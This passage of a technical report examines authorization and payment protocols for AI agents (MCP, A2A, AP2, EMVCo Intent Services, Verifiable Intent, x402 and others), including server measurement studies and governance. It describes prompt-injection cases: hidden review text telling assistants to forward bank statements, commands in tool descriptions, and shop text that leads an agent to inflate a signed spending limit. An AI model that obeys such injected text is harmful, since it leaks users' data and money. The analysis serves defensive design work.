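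| June 2025 | Servers accept only tokens issued for them and never pass them on | Automatic registration, short-lived tokens |
| November 2025 | As in June | Identifying a client by a web address, asking for permissions as needed |
| July 2026 | Clients check which authorization server answered, if it identifies itself | Authorization servers identify themselves |

The launch specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), left authorization for later. At first, users downloaded servers and ran them on their own computers, according to AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2*. Such a server runs with the user's permissions. To reach an online service, it usually reads an API key, a fixed secret, from the computer's settings. The specification still calls for local servers to work this way.

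Companies then began to offer servers over the web, where anyone could reach them. The March 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), added OAuth 2.1, an IETF draft that combines OAuth 2.0 with its later fixes. It required PKCE for all clients, including apps that can keep a secret, for which the IETF's best practice only recommends it. It also encouraged authorization servers to let unknown clients register themselves automatically, because Maria may connect any assistant to any service, even if their developers have never heard of each other.

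Some developers objected that every MCP server now had to issue its own tokens. Parecki (2025), in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP*, traced the problem to a rule that clients look for the authorization server's details at the MCP server's own address, so the two had to be, or appear to be, the same system. He proposed that the MCP server instead publish a short file naming the authorization server it uses. Parecki edits OAuth standards and works for Okta, which sells authorization servers and so stood to gain from the separation. But the separation also spared small developers from building a login system.

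The June 2025 revision adopted the proposal and limited each token to one server. Model Context Protocol (2025) requires the client to name the server it wants to reach when it asks for a token, and requires the server to reject any token issued for another. A malicious server that receives Maria's token therefore can't use it to read her files elsewhere. The protection depends on the authorization server, which may ignore the name the client sends. It also doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen mail token at the mail server, because the token is still a bearer token.

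Automatic registration was the preferred method for only eight months. Parecki had warned that most commercial services would not allow it, because it left no record of who had made a client. Developers whose login system lacked the feature had to build an intermediary to register clients on its behalf, which Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025) describes as slow and error-prone. Since November 2025, MCP's preferred method has been for a client to identify itself by a web address where its developer publishes the client's name and return addresses. This ties the client to a domain the developer controls. A malicious program on Maria's computer may still be able to identify itself with another app's address.

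The July 2026 revision formally deprecated automatic registration. It also addressed the mix-up attack that Fett and colleagues had found in OAuth ten years earlier, in which a client sends an honest authorization server's code to a malicious one. The authorization server can now include its name in its reply, and the client must check that the name matches the one it expected. But Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) only recommends including the name. If a server neither includes it nor advertises that it does, the client proceeds without the check. MCP's maintainers expect to require the name in a later version.

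Keeping authorization optional is defensible, since a server that publishes weather forecasts has nothing to protect and a login would only put people off. The specification could have required authorization for servers that expose private data or change anything, but it leaves that decision to each developer.

### What deployed servers do

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how developers used that freedom. They collected 28,715 possible addresses from two search engines that index internet-connected machines. They sent each address the message that opens an MCP connection, and 7,973 answered as live servers.

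| What the server requires | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No credentials | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One belonged to a company that had meant it for internal use, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records containing customers' names, addresses and phone numbers.

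The researchers then looked for flaws in the OAuth servers. Their tests needed automatic registration, which 1,118 of the 2,428 servers supported. They excluded duplicates, broken servers and 316 servers that strict company controls kept them from testing, which left 119. All 119 had at least one flaw, and 96.6% had a flaw in automatic registration. These results can't be extended to all OAuth servers, because the sample left out those with the tightest controls and included only servers that supported automatic registration, which MCP has since deprecated.

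A later survey, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), found less use of OAuth. In July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 servers from eleven sources, including code repositories and MCP directories, and tested 414 of them. About 380, or 91.8%, had no OAuth. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, which also counts servers without OAuth, some of which may require a fixed key. Padilla's search probably picked up more hobby projects. Of the servers confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Padilla also tested without credentials, which may have skewed the results towards open servers.

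Padilla found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, including one that let outsiders tamper with a server's database queries. The 640 servers also offered 687 tools that could run commands on the host computer without access controls. Neither survey weights servers by use, so an abandoned demonstration counts as much as a service with a million users. Still, the record shows that many developers skip an optional protection even when their tools can do serious damage.

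### A valid token and a misled model

Suppose Maria's assistant can read and send her mail, and she connects it to a shop's server. A product review in the shop contains hidden text that tells AI assistants to forward bank statements to a stranger. If the model obeys, the client sends the mail server a correct request with a valid token. The mail server can't distinguish this request from one Maria asked for.

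The instruction can also come from a server's own tool descriptions. Padilla points out that models read these as trusted context, so a dishonest server can hide commands in them. The server can also change what a tool does after Maria has approved the connection. After reading text from strangers, a model decides when to use the token, whereas an ordinary OAuth app follows a developer's fixed code.

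Limiting each token to one server doesn't help, because the mail token never leaves the mail server. Narrower permissions help because the mail server rejects any attempt by the model to send mail if Maria granted only permission to read. Since July 2026, each web request also includes the tool's name in its header, so a company's gateway can allow search_mail and block send_mail without reading the rest of the message.

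MCP lets a client start with few permissions and request more when a server refuses a call. But the specification recommends that the client request its old permissions again along with the new one, so that it keeps the access it needs for other tasks. An assistant that runs for months will therefore tend to accumulate permissions.

A server can also pause a call and ask the user to confirm it. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, the database company Supabase said this would let its tools check with the user before running a query that deletes data. This comes close to transaction binding and informed consent, but each server decides whether to ask. Maria's answer also returns through the client, so the server has no independent proof that she gave it.

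### When one server calls another

Many MCP servers are intermediaries that connect users to another company's service, including 81 of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested. The easiest way to build one is to forward the user's token to that service. The service would then be accepting a token that was not meant for it, and its records might not show that an intermediary was involved. MCP has banned forwarding these tokens since June 2025. The intermediary must get its own token from the service, so Maria makes two separate grants, one to the client and one to the intermediary.

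The two grants can still be confused, for example when an MCP server gives assistants access to a photo service and is registered with that service under one fixed identifier.

1. Maria connects her assistant and approves the MCP server on the photo service's page. The photo service remembers her choice.
2. An attacker registers his own client with the MCP server and sends Maria a link that starts a new login.
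3. The photo service recognises the MCP server's identifier and skips the approval page.
4. The MCP server finishes the login and sends the authorization code to the attacker's client, which exchanges it for a token.

Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, because a program uses its authority for the wrong person. MCP requires such a server to ask Maria to approve each newly registered client before sending her to the photo service. The rule protects her only if the server's developer implements it.

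### How the user disappears from a chain of agents

Suppose the assistant hires a travel agent program, which calls an airline's booking service. If the travel agent uses its own credentials, the airline doesn't learn that Maria is behind the request. If it uses Maria's token, the airline sees Maria but can't tell that two programs acted for her. Either way, the records are incomplete, and nobody can cancel only the travel agent's authority.

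The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, published in August, acknowledges that MCP authorization assumes a person will approve access in a browser. It notes that callers are increasingly agents that run in the cloud while the user is away or delegate narrower authority to other agents, and that developers now handle these cases by pasting in API keys and using long-lived tokens.

A token that names both parties would solve much of this. The IETF's token exchange standard, RFC 8693 (2020), already supports this. The travel agent exchanges the token it received for a new one from an authorization server, with Maria as the subject and the travel agent as the actor. The new token can also list the assistant as an earlier actor. But the standard requires the receiving service to base its decision only on the subject and the current actor. The airline could therefore record the whole chain,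 but it could not refuse a request because of an untrusted agent near the start. The list of actors is also optional, and every authorization server along the way has to support it.

Authorization is simpler within companies because an employer can decide for its staff. Parecki helped write an IETF proposal for this case, the Identity Assertion Authorization Grant. An employee signs in to the assistant through the company's login system. That system issues a signed statement identifying the employee and the assistant, which the MCP server's authorization server exchanges for a token. The employee doesn't have to approve each tool separately, and the company can cut off access in one place.

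| Method | Whom or what it identifies | Status in MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Client's web address | The application | Preferred since November 2025, based on an IETF draft |
| Employer-managed authorization | The employee and the application | Stable optional extension |
| Token exchange | The user and the agent acting | IETF standard, with its use for agents still to be defined |
| Workload identity | An agent running as a cloud program | Planned |
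| DPoP | The holder of the token's key | Not yet final |

The OpenID Foundation argued for tokens of this kind in its October 2025 paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. It said agents should act under explicit delegation instead of impersonating the user, and warned that people who face constant approval requests stop reading them. The foundation has since run tests in which companies connect their products. Its *Gartner IAM Summit MCP Security Interop 1* (2026) explains that software on managed office computers can block unauthorised assistants, but assistants in the cloud or on personal devices need another method, such as OAuth tokens issued only to approved clients.

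NIST's work is less advanced. In February 2026 it consulted on how existing standards, including OAuth and MCP, could identify agents and record what they do, but the consultation places no requirements on anyone. Proposals for the simpler parts of the problem have moved fastest because an employer can impose a rule on its own staff and suppliers, while a chain that crosses several companies needs all of them to change their software.

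### Who controls MCP and A2A

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The new foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. According to *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), its purpose was to keep agents from splitting into incompatible systems controlled by different vendors.

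The foundation's governing board controls the budget, recruits members and admits new projects, but it doesn't decide what goes into the MCP specification. As is usual at the Linux Foundation, the top tier of paying members appoints representatives to the board. The first members of that tier were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

That power belongs to MCP's maintainers, who serve as individuals, with no seats reserved for companies. In November 2025 there were nine lead and core maintainers and 58 others. Under the rules at the time of the transfer, the lead maintainers, including MCP's co-inventor David Soria Parra of Anthropic, could veto any decision. Anyone can propose a change or join the interest group on authorization, but the group only advises, and its charter leaves acceptance to the maintainers. Proposals that fit the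 maintainers' published priorities get a faster review.

MCP is therefore more open to outside participants than EMVCo, but a small group makes the final decisions. Companies have no reserved seats, which limits sponsors' formal control, but they can still influence the protocol by employing maintainers and paying people to work on it. The companies behind popular assistants also have the kind of power over MCP that browser makers had over FIDO. If they don't implement DPoP, few MCP servers will be able to require it.

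The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers messages between agents. Google announced it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists its skills, its address and the credentials it accepts. Another agent reads the card, sends a task and receives progress reports and results. Agents obtain credentials outside the protocol, for example through OAuth, and digitally signing the card is optional.

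A2A's governance began with seats held by companies. After IBM merged a rival protocol into A2A in August 2025, the steering committee had one representative each from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow and IBM. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol, so the great majority had no vote on that committee. The eight companies with seats include several of the largest sellers of cloud services and business software, and none of them represents the people the agents act for.

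### Rules that neither protocol can express

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, scored five agent protocols on six abilities that a group of agents would need to make decisions together: admitting members, debating, voting, recording dissent, referring a decision to a person, and keeping a record that outsiders can replay. Each ability was worth up to two points. MCP and A2A each scored one out of twelve, MCP for partial records and A2A for a partial form of membership.

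The test is harsh on protocols designed to call a tool or delegate a task, since an agent that looks up a receipt has no group to vote with. But records and human approval matter even to a single user. MCP received its point partly because its sessions kept track of a connection, and the July 2026 version removed them. An optional A2A extension adds identifiers that link related requests, but it doesn't produce a log that would reveal tampering. A2A also lets agents keep their plans and tools private, which protects their makers' business secrets. Xiong and colleagues note that this privacy also makes it harder to decide who is liable when something goes wrong.

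The same researchers list human approval as an A2A feature because a task can pause for a person's input. Kang and Diponegoro list it as absent because the protocol has no rule for when a task must pause. The stricter reading matters more for Maria, since an agent that never pauses still complies with the protocol.

Maria might want her assistant to forward receipts but never bank statements, to ask before it cancels a booking, and to keep her address from any agent it hires. MCP's permissions are names that each service invents, such as files:read, and an A2A card describes what an agent can do, not what Maria has forbidden. Neither protocol has a standard way to state limits like hers so that every later service in the chain must enforce them. She can type them into the assistant, but then only the model enforces them, and it can be misled. For purchases, companies have started writing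 such limits into signed mandates.

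## Signed mandates for agent purchases: AP2 and its gaps, 2025 to 2026

A payment token can limit Maria's agent to one shop and $120, but not to road-running shoes in size 8. A mandate can cover more because it lists her conditions in a signed file that the shop and her wallet check against the basket. Google published the best-known design, AP2, in September 2025. Its first version mainly covered purchases that the user approves on the spot. In April 2026 Google released version 0.2, which also covers purchases made while the user is away, and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance.

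AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection. The protocol is therefore designed to limit the damage a misled agent can do, rather than to make the agent trustworthy. It requires ordinary program code, not a language model, to carry out every check.

### Five roles and two mandates

| Role | What it does | In Maria's case |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the product, fills the basket and drafts the mandates | Her AI assistant |
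| Trusted surface | Shows her the mandates and obtains her approval | A confirmation screen |
| Credential provider | Checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token | Her phone wallet |
| Merchant | Signs the basket and checks the checkout mandate | The shoe shop |
| Merchant payment processor | Checks that the token belongs to this basket and takes the payment | The shop's payment company |

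Only the trusted surface has to work without a language model. One company may play several or all of the five roles. The confirmation screen can be part of the agent's own app, as long as ordinary code runs it.

The checkout mandate proves to the shop that Maria agreed to buy certain items. The payment mandate proves to her wallet, the card network and the processor that she agreed to pay. Each mandate can be closed, which approves one finished basket, or open, which sets conditions for a basket that doesn't exist yet.

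A hash ties the two closed mandates together. When the basket is ready, the shop signs a file that lists its contents and price. Both mandates then carry the hash of that file:

checkout_hash = transaction_id = H(signed basket)

If someone attaches Maria's payment mandate to a different basket, the hashes differ and the check fails. SET's dual signature served much the same purpose in 1996. As in SET, the wallet can confirm that a payment belongs to a particular basket without learning the basket's contents. AP2 also requires a random element in the shop's signature. Without it, a company that held only the hash could compute the hashes of likely baskets until one matched.

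### When Maria approves the basket herself

1. The agent fills a basket with the $110 shoes, and the shop signs it.
2. The agent asks Maria's wallet which cards she can use and picks one.
3. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, and passes them to the trusted surface.
4. The trusted surface shows Maria the shoes, the shop and the price. She approves with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
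5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the wallet, which checks it and returns a token for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the checkout mandate and the token to the shop. The shop compares the hash with the basket it signed.
7. The processor checks that the token belongs to this basket and takes the payment. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

Maria sees the finished basket in step 4, so the mandates add little that a normal checkout page couldn't provide. AP2 acknowledges that such a page could often replace this flow.

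### When the agent buys while Maria is asleep

Suppose Maria tells the agent to buy the shoes by Friday if they cost no more than $120. The agent drafts two open mandates, and she approves them on the trusted surface before going to bed.

| Maria's condition | How the open mandates express it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of these shoes in size 8 | A list of acceptable product numbers, with a quantity of one | The shop |
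| Only from this shop | A list of allowed sellers | The shop and the wallet |
| No more than $120 | A maximum of 12,000 cents | The wallet |
| By Friday | An expiry time | The shop and the wallet |
| Only if she can return them | No standard condition exists | Nobody |

Both open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the matching private key. If Maria allows three shops, the agent can show each shop only that shop's name on the list.

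Two nights later the price drops to $110. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs it. This time the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. Each closed mandate carries the basket's hash and a hash of the corresponding open mandate. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the wallet and both checkout mandates to the shop. The wallet and the shop each check the signatures and compare the purchase with Maria's conditions. The payment then proceeds as before.

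If shipping brings the total to $131, the wallet must refuse. An unwanted warranty is harder to stop. The shop has to reject a basket with an extra item, but the shop may have planted the text that told the agent to add it. The wallet receives only the amount, so it would approve a $5 warranty that brings the total to $115. Maria could prove the mismatch later if she could get the signed basket.

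Others may fill the gap in the last row of the table, because AP2 lets anyone define new kinds of condition. A shop or wallet that doesn't recognise a condition must treat it as failed. This protects Maria, but her order would be refused, or sent back to her for approval, at every shop that hadn't adopted the new condition, so the first users of any new condition would get little from it.

### Replay in the first version

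A replay is the reuse of a genuine approval. A thief can do this, but agents also often resend a request after a connection fails. Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) found in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* that AP2's first version required a valid signature and an expiry time but did not require a verifier to accept each mandate only once. It also didn't require a processor serving many shops to check that a mandate was meant for the shop presenting it.

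In the simulation, a verifier that did only what the specification required stopped none of the attacks. A second verifier, which also checked that each mandate was used only once and that it matched the agent, task and shop, stopped all of them. Each added check caught attacks that the other missed. The baseline's failure was predictable, since it had no test for replays. The timing result is more useful. The added checks took about 3.8 milliseconds per payment at 10,000 payments a second, so delay is a weak reason to leave them out.

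Version 0.2 ties each closed mandate to one signed basket and each open mandate to one agent's key. But an open mandate covers no particular basket, so a faulty agent could use Maria's open mandate to buy the shoes twice, from two of her allowed shops. AP2 forbids the agent to sign a second purchase until it holds a receipt showing that the first one failed. Because the designers chose not to trust the agent, its developer has to put this rule in code that the language model can't influence. Wallets, networks and processors "MAY" reject the second purchase, but they don't have to. By this report's definition, single use of an open mandate is therefore a dropped property on the receiving side.

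Attackers can also get around the repair by using the old version. In a later test, an agent didn't check the shop's advertised protocol strictly enough and connected to an impostor that supported only version 0.1, so the purchase lost the newer protections. Chip cards had the same problem when attackers could fall back on the magnetic stripe.

### A valid signature on the wrong instructions

That test comes from *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, August 2026), the broadest study of AP2 so far. It catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 and considered five types of deployment: a single agent on each side, single agents with separate tool servers, teams of agents, a marketplace that represents many sellers, and a tool server shared by the shopper's and the shop's agents. Eight threats scored high in at least one type.

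| What goes wrong | Threats | Rated high |
|---|---|---|
| The mandate's content differs from what the user wanted | 10 | 2 |
| A verifier credits an approval to the wrong party | 9 | 1 |
| A participant relies on a program or service it shouldn't trust | 13 | 3 |
| An approval comes loose from the transaction it was for | 9 | 1 |
| The records hide who was responsible | 7 | 1 |

Their central finding concerns the first row. In one demonstration, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. The shop writes in its product terms that the purchase may need some headroom, so the agent drafts an open mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on who may be paid. The confirmation screen presents the extra $30 as headroom, and the user approves. The shop then charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature and check is valid. The attack also requires a developer to have loosened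 the agent's rule for flagging such changes.

AP2 protects a mandate only once somebody signs it. Before that, the agent reads product pages, tool results and messages from other agents, and none of this text is part of what Maria signs. AP2 also lets each developer decide how the agent works out what the user wants. A language model turns Maria's "no more than $120" into the number in the mandate, and a misled model can write a different number.

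Aviv and colleagues suggest tying this earlier material to the mandate. This would help settle disputes by showing which page misled the agent, but it wouldn't stop the purchase, because a shop can sign a misleading description as easily as an honest one. Under their other, more direct proposals, text from a shop could report a price but never justify a higher limit. The trusted surface would show the exact maximum, point out when the mandate names no shop, and refuse a limit above the user's own. For that last check, the trusted surface must get the limit from Maria rather than from the agent, perhaps by having her type it in.

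AP2's documentation reasonably defends mandates on the grounds that they cap the damage even when the agent chooses badly. If Maria's mandate names one shop and a limit of $120, she can't lose more than $120 or pay anyone else, provided the wallet enforces these limits and accepts the mandate only once. But a tight mandate takes work to write and leaves the agent little to decide. If Maria wants the agent to find her comfortable shoes for a trip, somebody has to list the acceptable products, and that will usually be the agent.

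Another of the eight threats resembles the unprotected PIN check on chip cards. Wallets and processors can use risk data to decide whether to ask the cardholder for further proof. In Google's reference code, the agent can write that data, and no verifier checks where it came from. A fraudster who runs his own agent could make it report that the extra check was already done. Aviv and colleagues want verifiers to accept risk data only when an authorised source has signed it.

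The list of eight depends on how the researchers scored the threats. They averaged a conventional severity score with a score for how much the AI agent adds to the danger, then multiplied by 0.97 because no one had yet seen the attacks outside a laboratory. A score of 7 or more counted as high.

| Threat | Conventional severity | Agent score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading text before signing | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2, high |
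| Replay by a single agent | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3, medium |

Replay is more severe by the conventional measure, but it ranks lower because it depends less on a language model. A bank that cared only about its losses might order the list differently. Eight outside experts who applied the same method reached the same severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. Their agreement shows that the method is repeatable, but it doesn't show that the method measures how much money people would lose.

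The researchers found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, and Google's public code covers only part of the protocol, so they built their own testbed. Their attacks show what can go wrong within AP2 but not how often it would happen with real shops and wallets, where an issuer's fraud checks might stop some of the payments. They also wrote a scanner for developers, which found 14 of the 18 weaknesses in the testbed. In every run on the multi-agent deployment, it missed the risk of misleading text before signing.

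### A monthly budget that nobody adds up

PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of Maria, who lets her agent spend $300 a month on groceries. Her month might go like this, with invented amounts after the first purchase.

| Purchase | Amount | Maria's total for the month |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket | $70 | $70 |
| Butcher | $110 | $180 |
| Online grocer | $90 | $270 |
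| Market stall | $60 | $330 |

The stall sees a $60 basket and a genuine approval. It has done nothing wrong, and it can't see the other three purchases.

AP2 does have a budget condition, which requires the verifier to add each approved payment to a running total. Shops can't do this, because the budget is part of the payment mandate and they check the checkout mandate. A wallet can, if every purchase goes through it. But if Maria's agent can use several wallets that don't share their totals, each may allow the full $300. With n such wallets, the agent can spend up to

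n × $300

in a month, or $900 with three wallets. The agent could keep the total itself, but then the limit would depend on the program it is supposed to restrain.

The budget condition also has no monthly reset, so Maria would need a separate mandate for each month. AP2 has no rule for refunds either, so if she returns $50 of groceries, the protocol doesn't add that $50 back to her budget.

### EMVCo's shared record

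EMVCo proposed a draft framework for agent payments on September 1, 2026, and invited comments until September 30 (EMVCo 2026). The draft describes "Intent Services", a common record in which payment companies could register what a consumer has authorized, look it up during a purchase and update it afterwards. According to Finovate, the participants in a payment would be able to see what the consumer authorized, whether it was still valid and how much of it the agent had used.

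Maria's $300 limit would go into the record once. After the third purchase the record would show $30 left, so her bank could refuse the $60 payment at the stall. The service would have to set the money aside as soon as a purchase began, or two shops that asked at the same moment would both see $30 available. The record could also track refunds, since the draft covers what happens after a transaction, and it could give Maria one place to cancel the agent's permission.

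A shared record would reduce privacy. AP2 is designed to show each company only the part of a mandate it needs, whereas the record would combine Maria's instructions to her agents with how far they had carried them out. It might include purchases she considered but never made. EMVCo intends only authorised parties to retrieve the data, which limits who can see it but not how much the service collects.

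It would also centralise control. Whoever ran the service could delay or refuse purchases, and an outage could stop every agent that relied on it. EMVCo's announcement doesn't name an operator. The draft covers only card payments, so groceries the agent paid for by bank transfer might not count towards the $300.

A simpler solution may be enough when the agent uses a single card. The issuer sees every payment on that card, so it could track the total spent if each payment included the mandate's number and limit. AP2 already lets a mandate restrict the agent to one card. Maria would no longer be able to let the agent choose between cards, but her shopping plans wouldn't need to go into a new shared database.

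Companies do not have to adopt Intent Services. Clinton Allen, who chairs EMVCo's task force on agent payments, told EMVCo's publication that the number of competing standards risked fragmenting the market. In Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026), the payments consultant Eric Grover welcomed the draft but called agreement among rival networks "notoriously slow and highly political".

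### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent, a signed record that doesn't need a central database. Mastercard published the specification and sample code in March 2026. Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, explains in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that the record links the cardholder's identity, her instructions and the agent's dealings with the shop. Each company sees only the details it needs. Fourez says the design fits AP2 but can also work with other protocols and payment networks.

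Mastercard already registered agents before letting them pay on its network. Its Verifiable Intent standard also attaches a proof to each transaction, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. Mastercard planned to build the standard into its Agent Pay service within months.

A signed record is hard to alter, so it could still prove in December that Maria allowed $300 of groceries in September. But the signature can't show that the agent has already spent $270, or that she has since changed her mind. Somebody has to keep an updated record of spending and cancellations, which is why EMVCo presents Intent Services as an addition to Verifiable Intent rather than a rival.

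Fourez asks how people can know that an agent is doing "exactly what we asked". Verifiable Intent can show that the agent followed the recorded instructions, but the camera buyer would have approved a record with an $80 limit.

### AP2 on the seven properties

Mandates are still optional even in Google's own shopping services. Shops sell inside Google's AI Mode and Gemini through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which has AP2 as an extension. Under UCP, mandates apply only if both the shop and the shopping platform declare support for them. Google's sample programs for AP2 use mock payment companies. Consumer demand may also be modest for now. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let one authorize payments.

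Because there was no complete deployment to examine, the right-hand column below is based on Google's reference code, the researchers' testbed and the choices the protocol leaves to companies.

| Property | Version 0.2 on paper | In practice, as of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Holder binding | Strong. An open mandate works only with the agent's key | Depends on how well the developer protects the key |
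| Transaction binding | Strong. Both closed mandates carry the basket's hash | Lost in part if an agent accepts version 0.1 |
| User verification | Partial. The trusted surface obtains approval, but companies choose the method | Weak in the reference code, where an agent can claim a check that never happened |
| Informed consent | Partial. Maria sees the mandate on a screen that no language model controls | Weak in the testbed, where a user approved a limit that a shop had inflated |
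| Limited authority | Strong for one purchase, partial for budgets and repeat use | Unproven, because no public wallets or shops enforce the full protocol |
| Revocation | Weak. Expiry is optional, and AP2 has no cancellation message | Left to the agent's app |
| Evidence | Strong for what the user approved, with no rules on storage | Untested in disputes between real companies |

The user verification score also depends on who signs for Maria. Under one of AP2's two models, she signs the mandate with a digital credential that her bank or another issuer gave her in advance. Under the other, the company behind the agent records her approval on its confirmation screen, then signs with its own key. The second model is easier to launch because Maria needs no credential. But the signature proves only that the company vouches for her approval, and the same company might be at fault if the agent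 buys the wrong thing.

Revocation is the weakest part of the design. The sample mandate in AP2's documentation expires after an hour, but Maria's has to last until Friday. If she finds the shoes in a local shop on Wednesday, she can tell the agent to stop, and the documentation advises developers to let users manage their active mandates. But there is no standard way to notify the merchant and the wallet that she has cancelled, so a faulty agent could still buy the shoes with a mandate that looked valid.

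AP2 provides much better evidence than the records British cardholders had to rely on. In a dispute, an outsider can check the signatures and hashes on the mandates, the basket and both receipts. Together, these records describe one purchase and expose nobody else's data. Murdoch and Anderson asked for such records in 2014. But AP2 does not specify how long companies must keep them or how a customer can obtain them. The customer's bank may hold the payment mandate while only the shop and the agent's company have the basket.

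Even a complete file leaves out Maria's conversation with the agent, so if she says she told it $120 and the mandate is for $150, the file supports the agent.

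## Who sets the rules for agent payments, and who pays for errors

AP2 has several rivals. Visa and Mastercard announced tokens for agents in April 2025, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released x402 in May. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September, the same month as AP2, and Visa followed with its Trusted Agent Protocol in October. Google's UCP came in January 2026. In March, Stripe and Tempo, a blockchain company Stripe helped create, launched the Machine Payments Protocol.

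### Five rival protocols

| Protocol | Sponsor | What it authenticates | Who holds the payment credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | The agent, and optionally the customer it represents | The agent's company, usually as a Visa token |
| ACP | OpenAI and Stripe | The shopping platform, and a purchase the user confirms on screen | The payment provider, which gives the shop a limited token |
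| UCP | Google, with Shopify and several retailers | The shopping platform, the user if she links her shop account, and the purchase if both sides use AP2 | A wallet such as Google Pay |
| x402 | Coinbase | One payment, but not the agent or the user | Whoever holds the key to the digital wallet, often the agent's software |
| Machine Payments Protocol | Stripe and Tempo | One payment or a series of them | The agent's wallet or its payment provider |

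The Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop recognise an agent by its signature. The agent's developer registers a public key with Visa, and the agent signs each request to a shop with the matching private key. As in OAuth 1.0, a thief who copies a signed request can't use it at another shop or send it again later.

ACP first supported purchases that users approve themselves. When a user presses "Buy" in a chat, the assistant's company asks the shop's server to open a checkout, and the server returns the price, tax and shipping. Once the user confirms the total, the payment provider issues a token that works only at that shop and up to that amount. The shop remains the seller, so it handles delivery, returns and disputes. UCP serves a similar purpose, but each shop publishes a file listing what its systems can do, and any shopping platform can read it.

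The other two protocols suit purchases too small for cards. Suppose Maria's agent wants a shoe review that costs two cents.

1. The agent requests the page.
2. The server answers with the web's long-unused code 402, "Payment Required", and states the price and where to send the money.
3. The agent signs a transfer of exactly two cents in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar, and repeats the request.
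4. The server has the transfer checked and recorded on a blockchain, then sends the page.

The signature gives x402 strong transaction binding because it covers the amount and the recipient. It doesn't show who asked the agent to pay, and there is no issuer to reverse the payment. The Machine Payments Protocol also accepts cards and lets an agent pay in sessions. For example, in a session an agent can set aside $5, sign a running total as it makes 1,000 requests at $0.002 each, and settle the $2 in one transfer.

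### Few purchases so far

OpenAI's Instant Checkout was the first large service built on ACP. From September 2025 it let Americans buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT. In March 2026 OpenAI scaled it back and steered purchases to merchants' own checkouts. Walmart had offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout. Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, said shoppers were about a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to Walmart's site. People who click through may already be more interested in buying, so the difference in checkouts may not explain the whole gap.

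x402 also started slowly. The analytics firm Artemis estimated in March 2026 that it carried about $28,000 a day, and that around half of the transactions were not real commerce. Coinbase gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation the next month. Visa's partners were still making few agent purchases in October.

A working paper by OpenAI's economists counted about 50 million shopping-related AI queries a day, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). The count includes questions such as how much running shoes cost, so it measures interest, not sales. Use of shopping agents is low, which EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* attributes to distrust, clumsy design and the small number of participating merchants.

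Sponsors are competing over a market that barely exists yet. The FIDO Alliance (2026) cites an estimate that agent commerce could reach $5 trillion a year by 2030, which helps explain their effort, but no current sales figure supports that estimate.

### Who has a vote

On April 28, 2026, the FIDO Alliance announced that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard had contributed Verifiable Intent. Its payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, will turn them into specifications. A new group on agent authentication will decide how a user delegates tasks to an agent and how a website checks that delegation. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair this group, with vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and the login company Okta.

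EMVCo is adapting its own standards for agent payments: 3-D Secure, payment tokens and Secure Remote Commerce, its common design for online card checkouts (EMVCo, 2025). Its task force on agent payments then produced the Intent Services draft.

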